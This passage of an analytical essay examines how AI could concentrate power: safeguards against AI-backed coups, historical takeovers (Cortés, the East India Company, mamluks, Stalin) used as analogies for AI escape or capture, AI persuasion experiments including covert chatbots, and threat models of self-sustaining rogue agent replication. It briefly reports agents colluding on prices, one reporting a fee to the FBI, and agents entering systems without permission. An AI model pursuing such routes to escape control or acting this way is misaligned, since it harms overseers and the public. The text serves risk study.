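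South Korea shows both the value of this rule and the difficulty of writing it. A law-abiding system would have refused to clear the chamber, because the constitution gives the Assembly the right to end martial law. But the president can declare martial law in an emergency, and judges took four months to rule on whether there had been one. A system that refused every order of doubtful legality could leave a country defenceless in a real crisis, while one that deferred to the president until a court had ruled would not have protected the Assembly that night. A narrower rule, that no system may use force against a parliament or a court, would be easier to write and would have been enough in this case.

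Governments should also buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. If six of the ten battalions used one company's model, a hidden loyalty in that model could by itself decide the outcome. If two companies supplied three battalions each, a plotter inside one company would control only three. This protection fails if the suppliers build on the same underlying model. It also does little against a president whom all the systems openly obey, so the rule about obeying the law is still needed.

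Independent auditors could check a model for hidden loyalties before a government relies on it. They would need access to its training data and records of who changed it, as well as the finished system, because a well-hidden loyalty might not appear in ordinary tests. A clean result would apply only to the version they examined, so each major update would need another audit.

Forethought proposes that AI companies guard against exclusive access by sharing their strongest capabilities with several parties, including different branches of government, and by telling outside overseers what their systems can do and how staff are using them. With wider access, more people could misuse or steal the systems. Giving a parliamentary committee and a court supervised access would carry less of that risk than publishing a model, and the executive would still not be the only branch able to use the model.

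All these measures would work better if people knew about them, because a secret safeguard could stop a coup that had begun but would not discourage anyone from attempting one. In Singh's account, commanders act on what they expect others to do. So if every officer knows that the army's AI systems will refuse an unlawful order, and that outsiders have checked this, a plotter will find it much harder to persuade anyone that the coup has already succeeded.

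## Conquest and capture by small groups and by agents

Officers who stage a coup already have rank and troops inside the state they attack. Others have gained control from less promising positions, including Spanish adventurers in the Americas, a trading company in India, slave soldiers in Egypt and an administrator in the Soviet Communist Party. Industries have also gained influence over the agencies that regulate them. These cases help show how an AI system, or a company that owns one, might gain power without starting with an army.

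### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he and his allies took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro led 168 soldiers into the Inca empire, which was even larger than the Aztec empire, and captured the emperor, Atahualpa.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses these conquests to argue that an AI system could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. He also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

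Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it has few resources, knows little about the region and is divided by infighting. He thinks the conquerors had somewhat better technology, and that experience had given them more diplomatic and strategic cunning. An AI system might similarly advise one human faction, help it win and end up as the real ruler.

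Historians object that the Spaniards were a small part of the force that won. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521, so only about one attacker in a hundred was Spanish. Carballo (2021) considers the conquest impossible without native allies in *Native conquistadors*, above all the Tlaxcalans, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Restall (2023) writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent histories in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* and calls it misleading even to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires.

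Kokotajlo also stresses alliances, so this objection doesn't refute him. But it raises the question of why such a small minority of the winning side ended up in charge. Carballo answers that the allies expected a different kind of empire. Mesoamerican conquerors usually taxed a defeated city and left its rulers, religion and economy alone, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct rule. Tlaxcala spent the rest of the century defending its partial autonomy.

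*Burying the White Gods* (2003) puts more weight on technology. On open ground, Spaniards with horses, steel armour and crossbows were almost invincible. Cortés wrote to his king that he had burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before the Tlaxcalans made peace. Ships mattered even more, because they could keep bringing reinforcements. Seven ships arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, and by April 1521 Cortés had about 900 soldiers. Many of his allies left him after a defeat. By his account, they came back just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows.

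If this is right, the Spanish advantage was large, and the conquest of Mexico is only weak evidence that a modest advantage is enough. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico, and infers that the Spaniards must have had better strategy too. But those warriors would also have lacked the Spaniards' ships.

The evidence that Cortés succeeded through cunning is weaker than the traditional story suggests. In that story, which Kokotajlo follows, Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. *Burying the White Gods* argues that Cortés probably seized Moctezuma only in April 1520, about five months after the Spaniards entered the city, when a rival Spanish force had landed to arrest Cortés. Cortés had a legal reason to claim earlier control. Spain's king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just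 war, and an early submission made later resistance treason. Cortés may therefore have spent the winter as a guest who relied on his hosts for food. Restall also rejects the idea that the Spaniards won by sheer cunning, and the news site ICT reports that he points instead to disease, local rivalries and steel.

Disease is the hardest factor to weigh. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in 1519 and 1520. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* attributes the speed of the conquest to the epidemic, partly because it killed Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's successor. *Burying the White Gods* does not consider smallpox decisive, because it killed Cortés's allies too. The epidemics of 1545 and 1576, which killed another 7 to 17 million people, came too late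 to explain his victory.

After readers raised the issue, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three histories. One was William Prescott's nineteenth-century classic, which tells the heroic version of the conquest that Dyck wants historians to leave behind. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo wrote down his expectations before reading Prescott's book and then checked them against it. He judged that Cortés had well over a 10% chance of winning without the epidemic, largely because Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before it arrived. That argument fails if Cortés was only a guest during those months. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said his reading had not changed his overall opinion.

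The limit seems right for Peru. Pizarro arrived during a war of succession and allied with Atahualpa's opponents. The war followed the deaths of the emperor Huayna Capac and his eldest son, possibly from smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. In July 2026, researchers identified a lost European strain of the virus in remains from northern Chile, according to Macdonald's *Chilean mummies reveal a lost lineage of smallpox*. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports that they found it in two of 13 people from a site used between about 1320 and 1680. Those dates are too broad to show whether smallpox arrived before Pizarro. Albuquerque didn't need an epidemic or a civil war, but he captured ports rather than empires.

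Resistance slowed the conquerors but came too late to stop them. The people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out in 1520 and killed at least 400 of them. In Peru, Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and destroyed four columns of reinforcements. The Incas also captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, and they were still fighting in 1572.

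An AI system could look for allies as Cortés did, by offering one side in an existing conflict something it needed. It might also copy itself to add to its forces, much as Spanish ships brought Cortés reinforcements. But the Aztecs could not reach the ports those ships came from, whereas a government can cut off the electricity to a data centre on its territory. People also have more warning than the Incas, who knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Governments and researchers are already preparing for attempts by AI systems to escape control.

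### The company that governed Bengal

The English East India Company shows how a business can become a government. London merchants founded it in 1600 with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. It had ships, credit and fortified trading posts, but these were not enough to defeat a strong state. When it fought the Mughal empire in the 1680s, it lost, paid a fine and had to ask the emperor's pardon. By the 1750s, the empire had broken up into provinces whose rulers competed with one another.

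Bengal was among the richest Mughal provinces. In 1757, at Plassey, Robert Clive led about 3,000 East India Company troops, most of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the province's ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah. Clive had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who would hold back his men in return for the throne. Bengal's leading bankers backed the plot, and most of Siraj ud-Daulah's army never fought.

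Mir Jafar then owed the Company huge sums and relied on its soldiers to keep him in power. When he could not pay enough, the Company replaced him. It won another war in 1764, and the following year the Mughal emperor granted it the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring regions, in return for a fixed annual payment. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early 1800s, it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

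The emperor's grant helped the Company raise money more easily than conquest alone would have. It gave the Company a recognised office, and at first Indian officials went on collecting the taxes under the Company's authority. The Company could buy a great deal in Bengal because the province already had bankers, tax records and professional soldiers for hire.

The Company's directors in London struggled to control their agents in India. A letter to Calcutta took about six months, and many Company officials returned to Britain with private fortunes. After a famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions in Bengal, the Company kept collecting taxes but still ran short of cash and asked the British government for a loan. Parliament used the request to impose the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about Indian government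 and revenue. Pitt's India Act of 1784 put the Company's political decisions under a government board.

The 1784 Act also declared that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes and honour. Governors kept conquering because they could finish a war before anyone in London could forbid it. In 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's Indian soldiers, Parliament transferred the Company's territories to the Crown. This came 101 years after Plassey, and the British state took over what the Company had built, so Indians did not regain power.

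The East India Company most closely resembles a company that controls AI systems. Such a company can also sign contracts, lend money and accept public duties. A weak government that hired the company to run its tax office might become unable to pay its soldiers without the company's help. The company's home government would be in a stronger position, as Parliament was, because it could change the company's legal rights and act against its directors and property. A foreign government that hired the company would be in a position closer to Bengal's.

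Modern communications remove the six-month delay, but AI systems also act much faster than governors did. If a company's agents make thousands of decisions between one board meeting and the next, its directors, like the Company's, may learn about a policy only after it has taken effect. And an AI workforce might never rebel, whereas the Company's soldiers did.

### Slave soldiers and a party secretary

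Some rulers have lost power to people they had chosen for their obedience. Medieval Muslim rulers often bought boys from distant regions, trained them as cavalry and freed them. These soldiers, called mamluks, had no local family or estates and depended on their master for promotion, so they seemed safer than nobles. In the 1240s, Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt built an elite regiment of them, the Bahriyya.

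Al-Salih died in November 1249 during a French invasion, which his mamluks helped defeat. His son Turanshah then favoured his own followers over the mamluks. The Bahriyya killed him in May 1250 and put al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, on the throne. She soon married a mamluk commander, Aybak, who became sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

The mamluks had military skill, and an invasion had made them indispensable, but they lacked a recognised right to rule. Aybak therefore shared the title of sultan with a child from the old dynasty, and from 1261 the regime kept a caliph in Cairo to give it religious authority. Mamluks also fought one another. Aybak had the leader of the Bahriyya murdered in 1254, and many of its members fled to Syria.

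The sultans' training made the Bahriyya serve al-Salih well, but their loyalty did not pass to his heir when the heir threatened their position. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem if they train a system to obey in familiar conditions and then its controller, task or prospects change. The analogy assumes that the system has something to protect, as the mamluks had lives and careers, and experiments have to settle whether it does. Unlike the sultans, developers can test copies of a system in thousands of invented situations.

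Joseph Stalin used an administrative job to take power in the Soviet Union. The Communist Party made him its General Secretary in April 1922, when he already belonged to the Politburo, its top committee. The post put him in charge of the Secretariat, which prepared the Politburo's papers and assigned about 10,000 party members a year to jobs. The provincial secretaries it placed could influence who became delegates to party congresses. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which chose the Politburo and the General Secretary. The historian Robert Daniels called this a circular flow of power.

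Stalin could therefore affect who would raise a question as well as how people would vote. In December 1922, Lenin, the party's leader, dictated a letter warning of the power Stalin had accumulated, and he soon added that the party should remove Stalin from his post. After Lenin died, party leaders had the letter read to separate groups of delegates at the May 1924 congress and assured them that Stalin would improve. The congress never debated it. Bachrach and Baratz would call this a nondecision, although Stalin did not bring it about alone. His rivals Zinoviev and Kamenev protected him because they feared Leon Trotsky more.

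When Zinoviev and Kamenev turned against Stalin in 1925, they lost the main vote at that year's congress by 559 to 65. Most of their support came from Leningrad, where Zinoviev ran the party organisation. So delegates on both sides voted largely with whoever controlled their local party.

The historian James Harris, in *Stalin as General Secretary* (2005), doubts that appointments alone made provincial officials loyal. The Secretariat had to fill too many posts to pick a Stalin supporter for each one. Harris argues that provincial secretaries backed Stalin because he protected them from rivals and critics in their own regions. One could test the two explanations by comparing the secretaries Stalin's staff selected with those local parties chose. If both groups backed him equally, the appointments mattered less than his protection.

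An AI system that screens job applicants, assigns staff and drafts meeting agendas would have some of the same powers. It would not need a public following, and each of its choices could look routine. But Stalin could also bargain with provincial secretaries, reward them and hold office himself. The system's influence would last only as long as officials accepted its choices, and a minister could end it with an order. Giving that order would be harder if the system had helped select most of the people who would advise the minister about it. Stalin kept power until he died in 1953, after the people with the formal right to remove him had come to depend on him.

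### Regulators and regulated firms

An industry can gain power over a public agency without replacing anyone who works there. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. Governments can do things for a firm that the firm cannot do alone, such as keeping competitors out of its market.

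Suppose a rule costs ten million households £2 a year each and gives five firms an extra £4 million each. The firms have good reason to pay for lawyers, experts and political campaigns, while hardly any household will spend an afternoon fighting over £2. The firms have an advantage because they are few, well informed and have a lot at stake.

Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where railways were more vulnerable to competition from trucks.

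This pattern fits Stigler's theory but does not prove capture, since a state might have other reasons to please farmers or protect its roads. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, sets a stricter standard. Anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, in terms others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended this change and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

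Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still helps the public but less than it should. The distinction affects the remedy. Abolishing a weakly captured food inspection agency would leave the public worse off, while better-funded inspectors or independent experts might fix the problem.

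Capture can also be reversed from inside. The economist Alfred Kahn, who became chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977, campaigned to remove the board's control over airline routes and fares. Congress passed a law to end that control in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

Lobbying by AI companies can follow the pattern Stigler described, but AI systems could also influence a regulator's daily work. Suppose a property developer supplies the AI system that a town's planning office uses, and the office's approval rate rises from 60% to 75%. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, an investigator could ask independent planners to review a sample of the decisions and judge whether they would have refused the extra applications. Evidence that the developer had trained the system to favour its own projects would then establish intent and action. If the bias came only from old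 planning records, the town might get the same bad buildings, but this would not count as capture.

### The problem of famous successes

All these cases are well known because somebody gained power. Kokotajlo denies picking his conquerors to suit his argument. They came from the same small part of Europe within a few decades, and he found Albuquerque only after predicting that a third example would exist. That is a good reason to think that Cortés and Pizarro were not simply lucky. But Kokotajlo searched for another success rather than for all the expeditions with similar advantages.

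Many of those attempts failed. Dyck describes a 1534 expedition to the northern Inca empire led by Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains. It lost many people in the snow of the Andes and found that other Spaniards had already claimed Quito. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela only from 1528 to 1556. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions adds that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who had no single empire to seize, and that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan or China.

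Suppose 100 expeditions set out, ten succeed, and nine of those ten had local allies. A historian who studies only the successes will conclude that allies were vital. To find out whether they were, the historian would also need to know how many of the 90 failed expeditions had allies.

| Failed expeditions that had allies | Success rate with allies | Success rate without allies |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 90 | 9 of 54 (17%) | 1 of 46 (2%) |
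| 81 of 90 | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

Allies make success about eight times as likely in the first row but make no difference in the second, even though the ten successes look the same in both.

The other patterns have the same gap. The French East India Company also hired Indian troops and backed rival princes, but it lost to the British. Turkish slave soldiers murdered the Abbasid caliph in 861, and the Ottoman Janissaries deposed several sultans, but neither group replaced the dynasty it served. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries in 1826. Lists of coups are better evidence about frequency because they include open attempts that failed.

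This objection doesn't refute Kokotajlo's narrower claim. He says only that conquest by a small group happens occasionally, and one case is enough to show that it is possible. But we can't use these cases to estimate how likely AI is to do the same, or to show that a small advantage is usually enough.

These cases also all involve human usurpers who needed human followers. Cortés had to share the spoils with his men and allies, and Stalin needed provincial secretaries who saw a benefit in supporting him. Followers could betray a leader or demand a larger share. Copies of one AI system might cooperate without such bargaining. The people of Tenochtitlan also had months to watch the Spaniards before they rebelled, but a fast-moving AI system might give its opponents much less time.

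An AI system has weaker legal standing than any of these usurpers. Aybak could become sultan, and the East India Company could hold the diwani in its own name. An AI system would need a front, as the Spaniards in Peru at first had in Manco Inca, and the front could turn against it, as Manco turned against the Spaniards.

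## Experiments on AI persuasion

An AI system that needs a human front could persuade people to act for it. The system's controller may also want to win over voters, customers or officials. Researchers can test persuasion more directly than most other routes to power, because they can pay people to talk to a chatbot and see whether their opinions or actions change.

### What the experiments measure

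In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to talk with an AI system that either argues for the statement or chats about something unrelated. Afterwards, participants rate the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other way, so a clear difference between their later ratings shows the effect of the argument.

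If the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to sign a petition, the difference between the two groups' rates is an estimate of Dahl's M.

An average shift of 10 points on a scale is hard to interpret, because everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five may have moved by 50 while the rest did not move. Neither result shows how many people would vote differently. Some researchers therefore measure behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving money, and some contact participants again months later.

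### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was human. Three of the experiments were about British policy questions.

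The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. Another group came from the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

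| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters returned for coaching, in which they studied the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

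The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. So the AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from supplying more information faster. The experiments did not test spoken conversations or meetings, where that advantage might shrink.

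In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

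### What raises the effect, and what it costs in accuracy

A larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults to learn why some AI systems persuade better than others. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. This may not hold for every model and design, since *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

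The most effective instruction in the *Levers* study was to concentrate on facts and evidence. A model given this instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the participant's views and background added less than one point.

Training for persuasion also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 replies and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Persuasive skill is therefore hard to monopolise, because a group that can't afford the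 largest models can still build a persuasive one.

More persuasive models were often less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so falsehoods do not seem to be the source of its persuasiveness. But people's judgment offers little protection against them. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

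In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The systems could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. Instructing them to give only accurate information greatly weakened their ability to promote conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Developers can therefore limit what other people do with their models, but a group that trains its own model can ignore those limits.

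### Voters and petitions

Opinions about candidates can be harder to change than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI systems argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters*, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. These effects were about four times as large as those of television advertising in earlier US elections.

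The shifts reached about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that roughly one in ten respondents there changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. American voters may have been harder to move because they already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, similar to the 36% to 42% after a month in the *Levers* study.

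Persuading people to act may take different methods from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI, which averaged seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

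The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the least effective of eight at getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on behaviour across combinations of models and instructions, though they had only 15 combinations to compare in one experiment and eight in the other. A politician might therefore use AI to mobilise supporters even if it converts few opponents.

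### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants had agreed to a conversation about the issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when a chatbot has to wait for its chance. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up.
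- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of argument from the covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. In Dahl's terms, M was about 0.01 and 0.21, respectively.

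The open conversation probably worked better for some reason other than its openness. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, but stopping the AI from using evidence sharply reduced its effect.

Attention is a more likely explanation. An open conversation keeps someone on one subject for several minutes, while a person who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely mention economic policy. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models changed people's opinions when told to argue for a side, but not when they only gave information.

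This would explain why AI can beat champion debaters in an experiment but barely move opinion in everyday use. Another explanation is that a covert chatbot may have to argue less forcefully to avoid being noticed. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly varying how often the chatbot raises the subject unprompted.

### What weakens persuasion outside the laboratory

Campaigns have to find their own audience. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes a firm that sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 AI conversations with voters. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted in the November 2026 US midterm elections replied to its chatbot.

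The people who do reply also hear opposing arguments. Most experiments test one persuader at a time, but rival campaigns can use equally good models, and their effects may partly cancel out. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for conspiracy theories. If both campaigns get their models from the same company, it could still favour one of them by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

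Distrust seems to be a weaker obstacle. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warning made ChatGPT 28% less effective at correcting their mistaken beliefs about economic policy.

Rules can limit an AI system's access to an audience. Messaging services can block automated accounts, and North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that a voter is talking to a virtual assistant. Results from experiments with openly identified AI suggest that disclosure will do little to protect people who keep talking, but it gives others the chance not to reply.

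The effect of a conversation the evening before an election has almost no time to fade, but a campaign that starts months earlier may have to talk to the same people again. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or increase it.

Tadepalli also looks for evidence of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertisements by spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This counts against a very large effect, but it is otherwise weak evidence, because many other things affect elections and polling errors, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

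### From a conversation to an electorate

A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. Suppose an election has one million voters, and a campaign texts the 500,000 who favour its opponent. The number of votes it changes is:

people texted × share who reply × share who talk at length × share who switch × share of the effect left on election day

On a low estimate, 1.7% of the 500,000 people reply and 15% of those talk at length, which gives 1,275 conversations. If one in 25 of these people switches, as in the American experiment, 51 change their minds. If a third of the effect lasts until election day, the campaign gains 17 votes. Applying the experimental result to all 500,000 people, with no decay, would give an estimate of 20,000 votes.

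A high estimate would have 10% reply, 20% of those talk at length, and one in ten switch, with the conversations taking place just before the vote. The campaign-texting firm in NPR's report says these reply and engagement rates are at the top of its usual range, but it counts ten or more texts as engagement, which may involve less attention than a paid experiment.

The last column of the table shows a different hypothetical case, in which half of the 500,000 use one company's chatbot, which covertly argues for the other candidate for eight weeks and changes the vote of one user in 100.

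| Assumption | Texting, low | Texting, high | Covert chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have the conversations | 1,275 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Share who switch | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Share of the effect left on election day | One third | All | All |
| Votes changed | 17 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so 2,500 switches change the margin by 5,000 votes, or half a percentage point, which could decide a close election.

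The company behind a popular chatbot might therefore gain more from a tiny effect on its many users than a campaign gains from a strong effect on the few voters who reply. But the covert experiment measured views on one policy, and votes for a candidate may be harder to change. The company would also have to hide the scheme from its staff and from outsiders who test the chatbot.

AI seems to make persuasion somewhat cheaper for ordinary campaigns. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, according to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). A campaign would still need a large budget, but with $1 million it could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000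 people instead of 10,000.

An AI system that advises officials does not have to compete for attention in the same way. The finance minister reads its recommendations because that is part of her job. She probably also knows more about budgets than most participants know about the issues they discuss. In the experiments with debaters, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among better-informed participants, but it was still 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among the less informed. An experiment with real officials would show whether the same is true of them.

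### Changing an answer and changing what people want

These experiments mostly concern decision power, or getting one's way on an open question. That doesn't always require a lasting change of mind. A referendum result stands even if voters return to their old views a month later, and a charity keeps a donation even if the donor's views change back too.

Preference power requires a more lasting influence on what people want. The small effect that remained after five to ten months shows that one conversation can affect people for months, but that effect concerned the policy the participants had discussed. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations could reduce people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days but did not increase it. People who are less confident may be easier to lead, or just more willing to listen to both sides.

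The eight-week experiment comes closest to testing preference power, because the chatbot was part of people's ordinary routine and concealed its purpose. But the chatbot argued about a single policy, and eight weeks is short compared with the years a ministry or a generation might take to change its priorities. A better test would randomly assign people to chatbots that emphasise different values and check years later whether their views had changed on issues the chatbots never discussed.

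## Tests and incidents of AI agents gaining money and computer access

An AI system that persuades someone may gain a vote or a donation. To keep running without its developer's help, it would also need a steady income and computers. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can do parts of this, and in 2026 several groups of agents entered computer systems without permission.

### What an agent would need to support itself

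METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers how AI agents outside anyone's control could sustain themselves. They would have to earn money, spend it on computing capacity to run more copies, and keep the authorities from shutting the copies down. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market for one common kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

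This analysis was done on paper, without testing real agents. A 5% share assumes that the agents could compete with human criminals while banks and police tried to stop them.

The needs depend on one another, as a simple model shows. Suppose each copy earns s dollars a month more than it costs to run, and setting up a new copy costs k dollars. Defenders shut down a share q of the copies every month. If the agents spend their whole surplus on new copies, their number changes each month by a factor of

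1 + s/k − q

Suppose each copy of an agent makes a profit of $200 a month and starting a new copy costs $1,000. If the agents spend all their profit on new copies, they can add 20% to their number each month. Starting from 100 copies, they would grow to about 314 in a year if defenders shut down 10% a month, but shrink to about 28 if defenders shut down 30%, even though every copy is profitable while it runs. Business trials give a rough idea of what an agent might earn, but there is much less evidence on what share of copies defenders would shut down each month.

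### Running a shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, published a simulation called Vending-Bench in early 2025. Each model ran a vending machine, starting with $500. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely. In one run, it decided to close the business and then reported the simulation's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

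The second version is harder. Agents face dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds over a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly eight times as much. The two human figures differ so much because the first is one person's result and the second is an estimate for skilled play.

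Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, ran rival machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models started to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier scores, because rivals affect how much each machine can earn.

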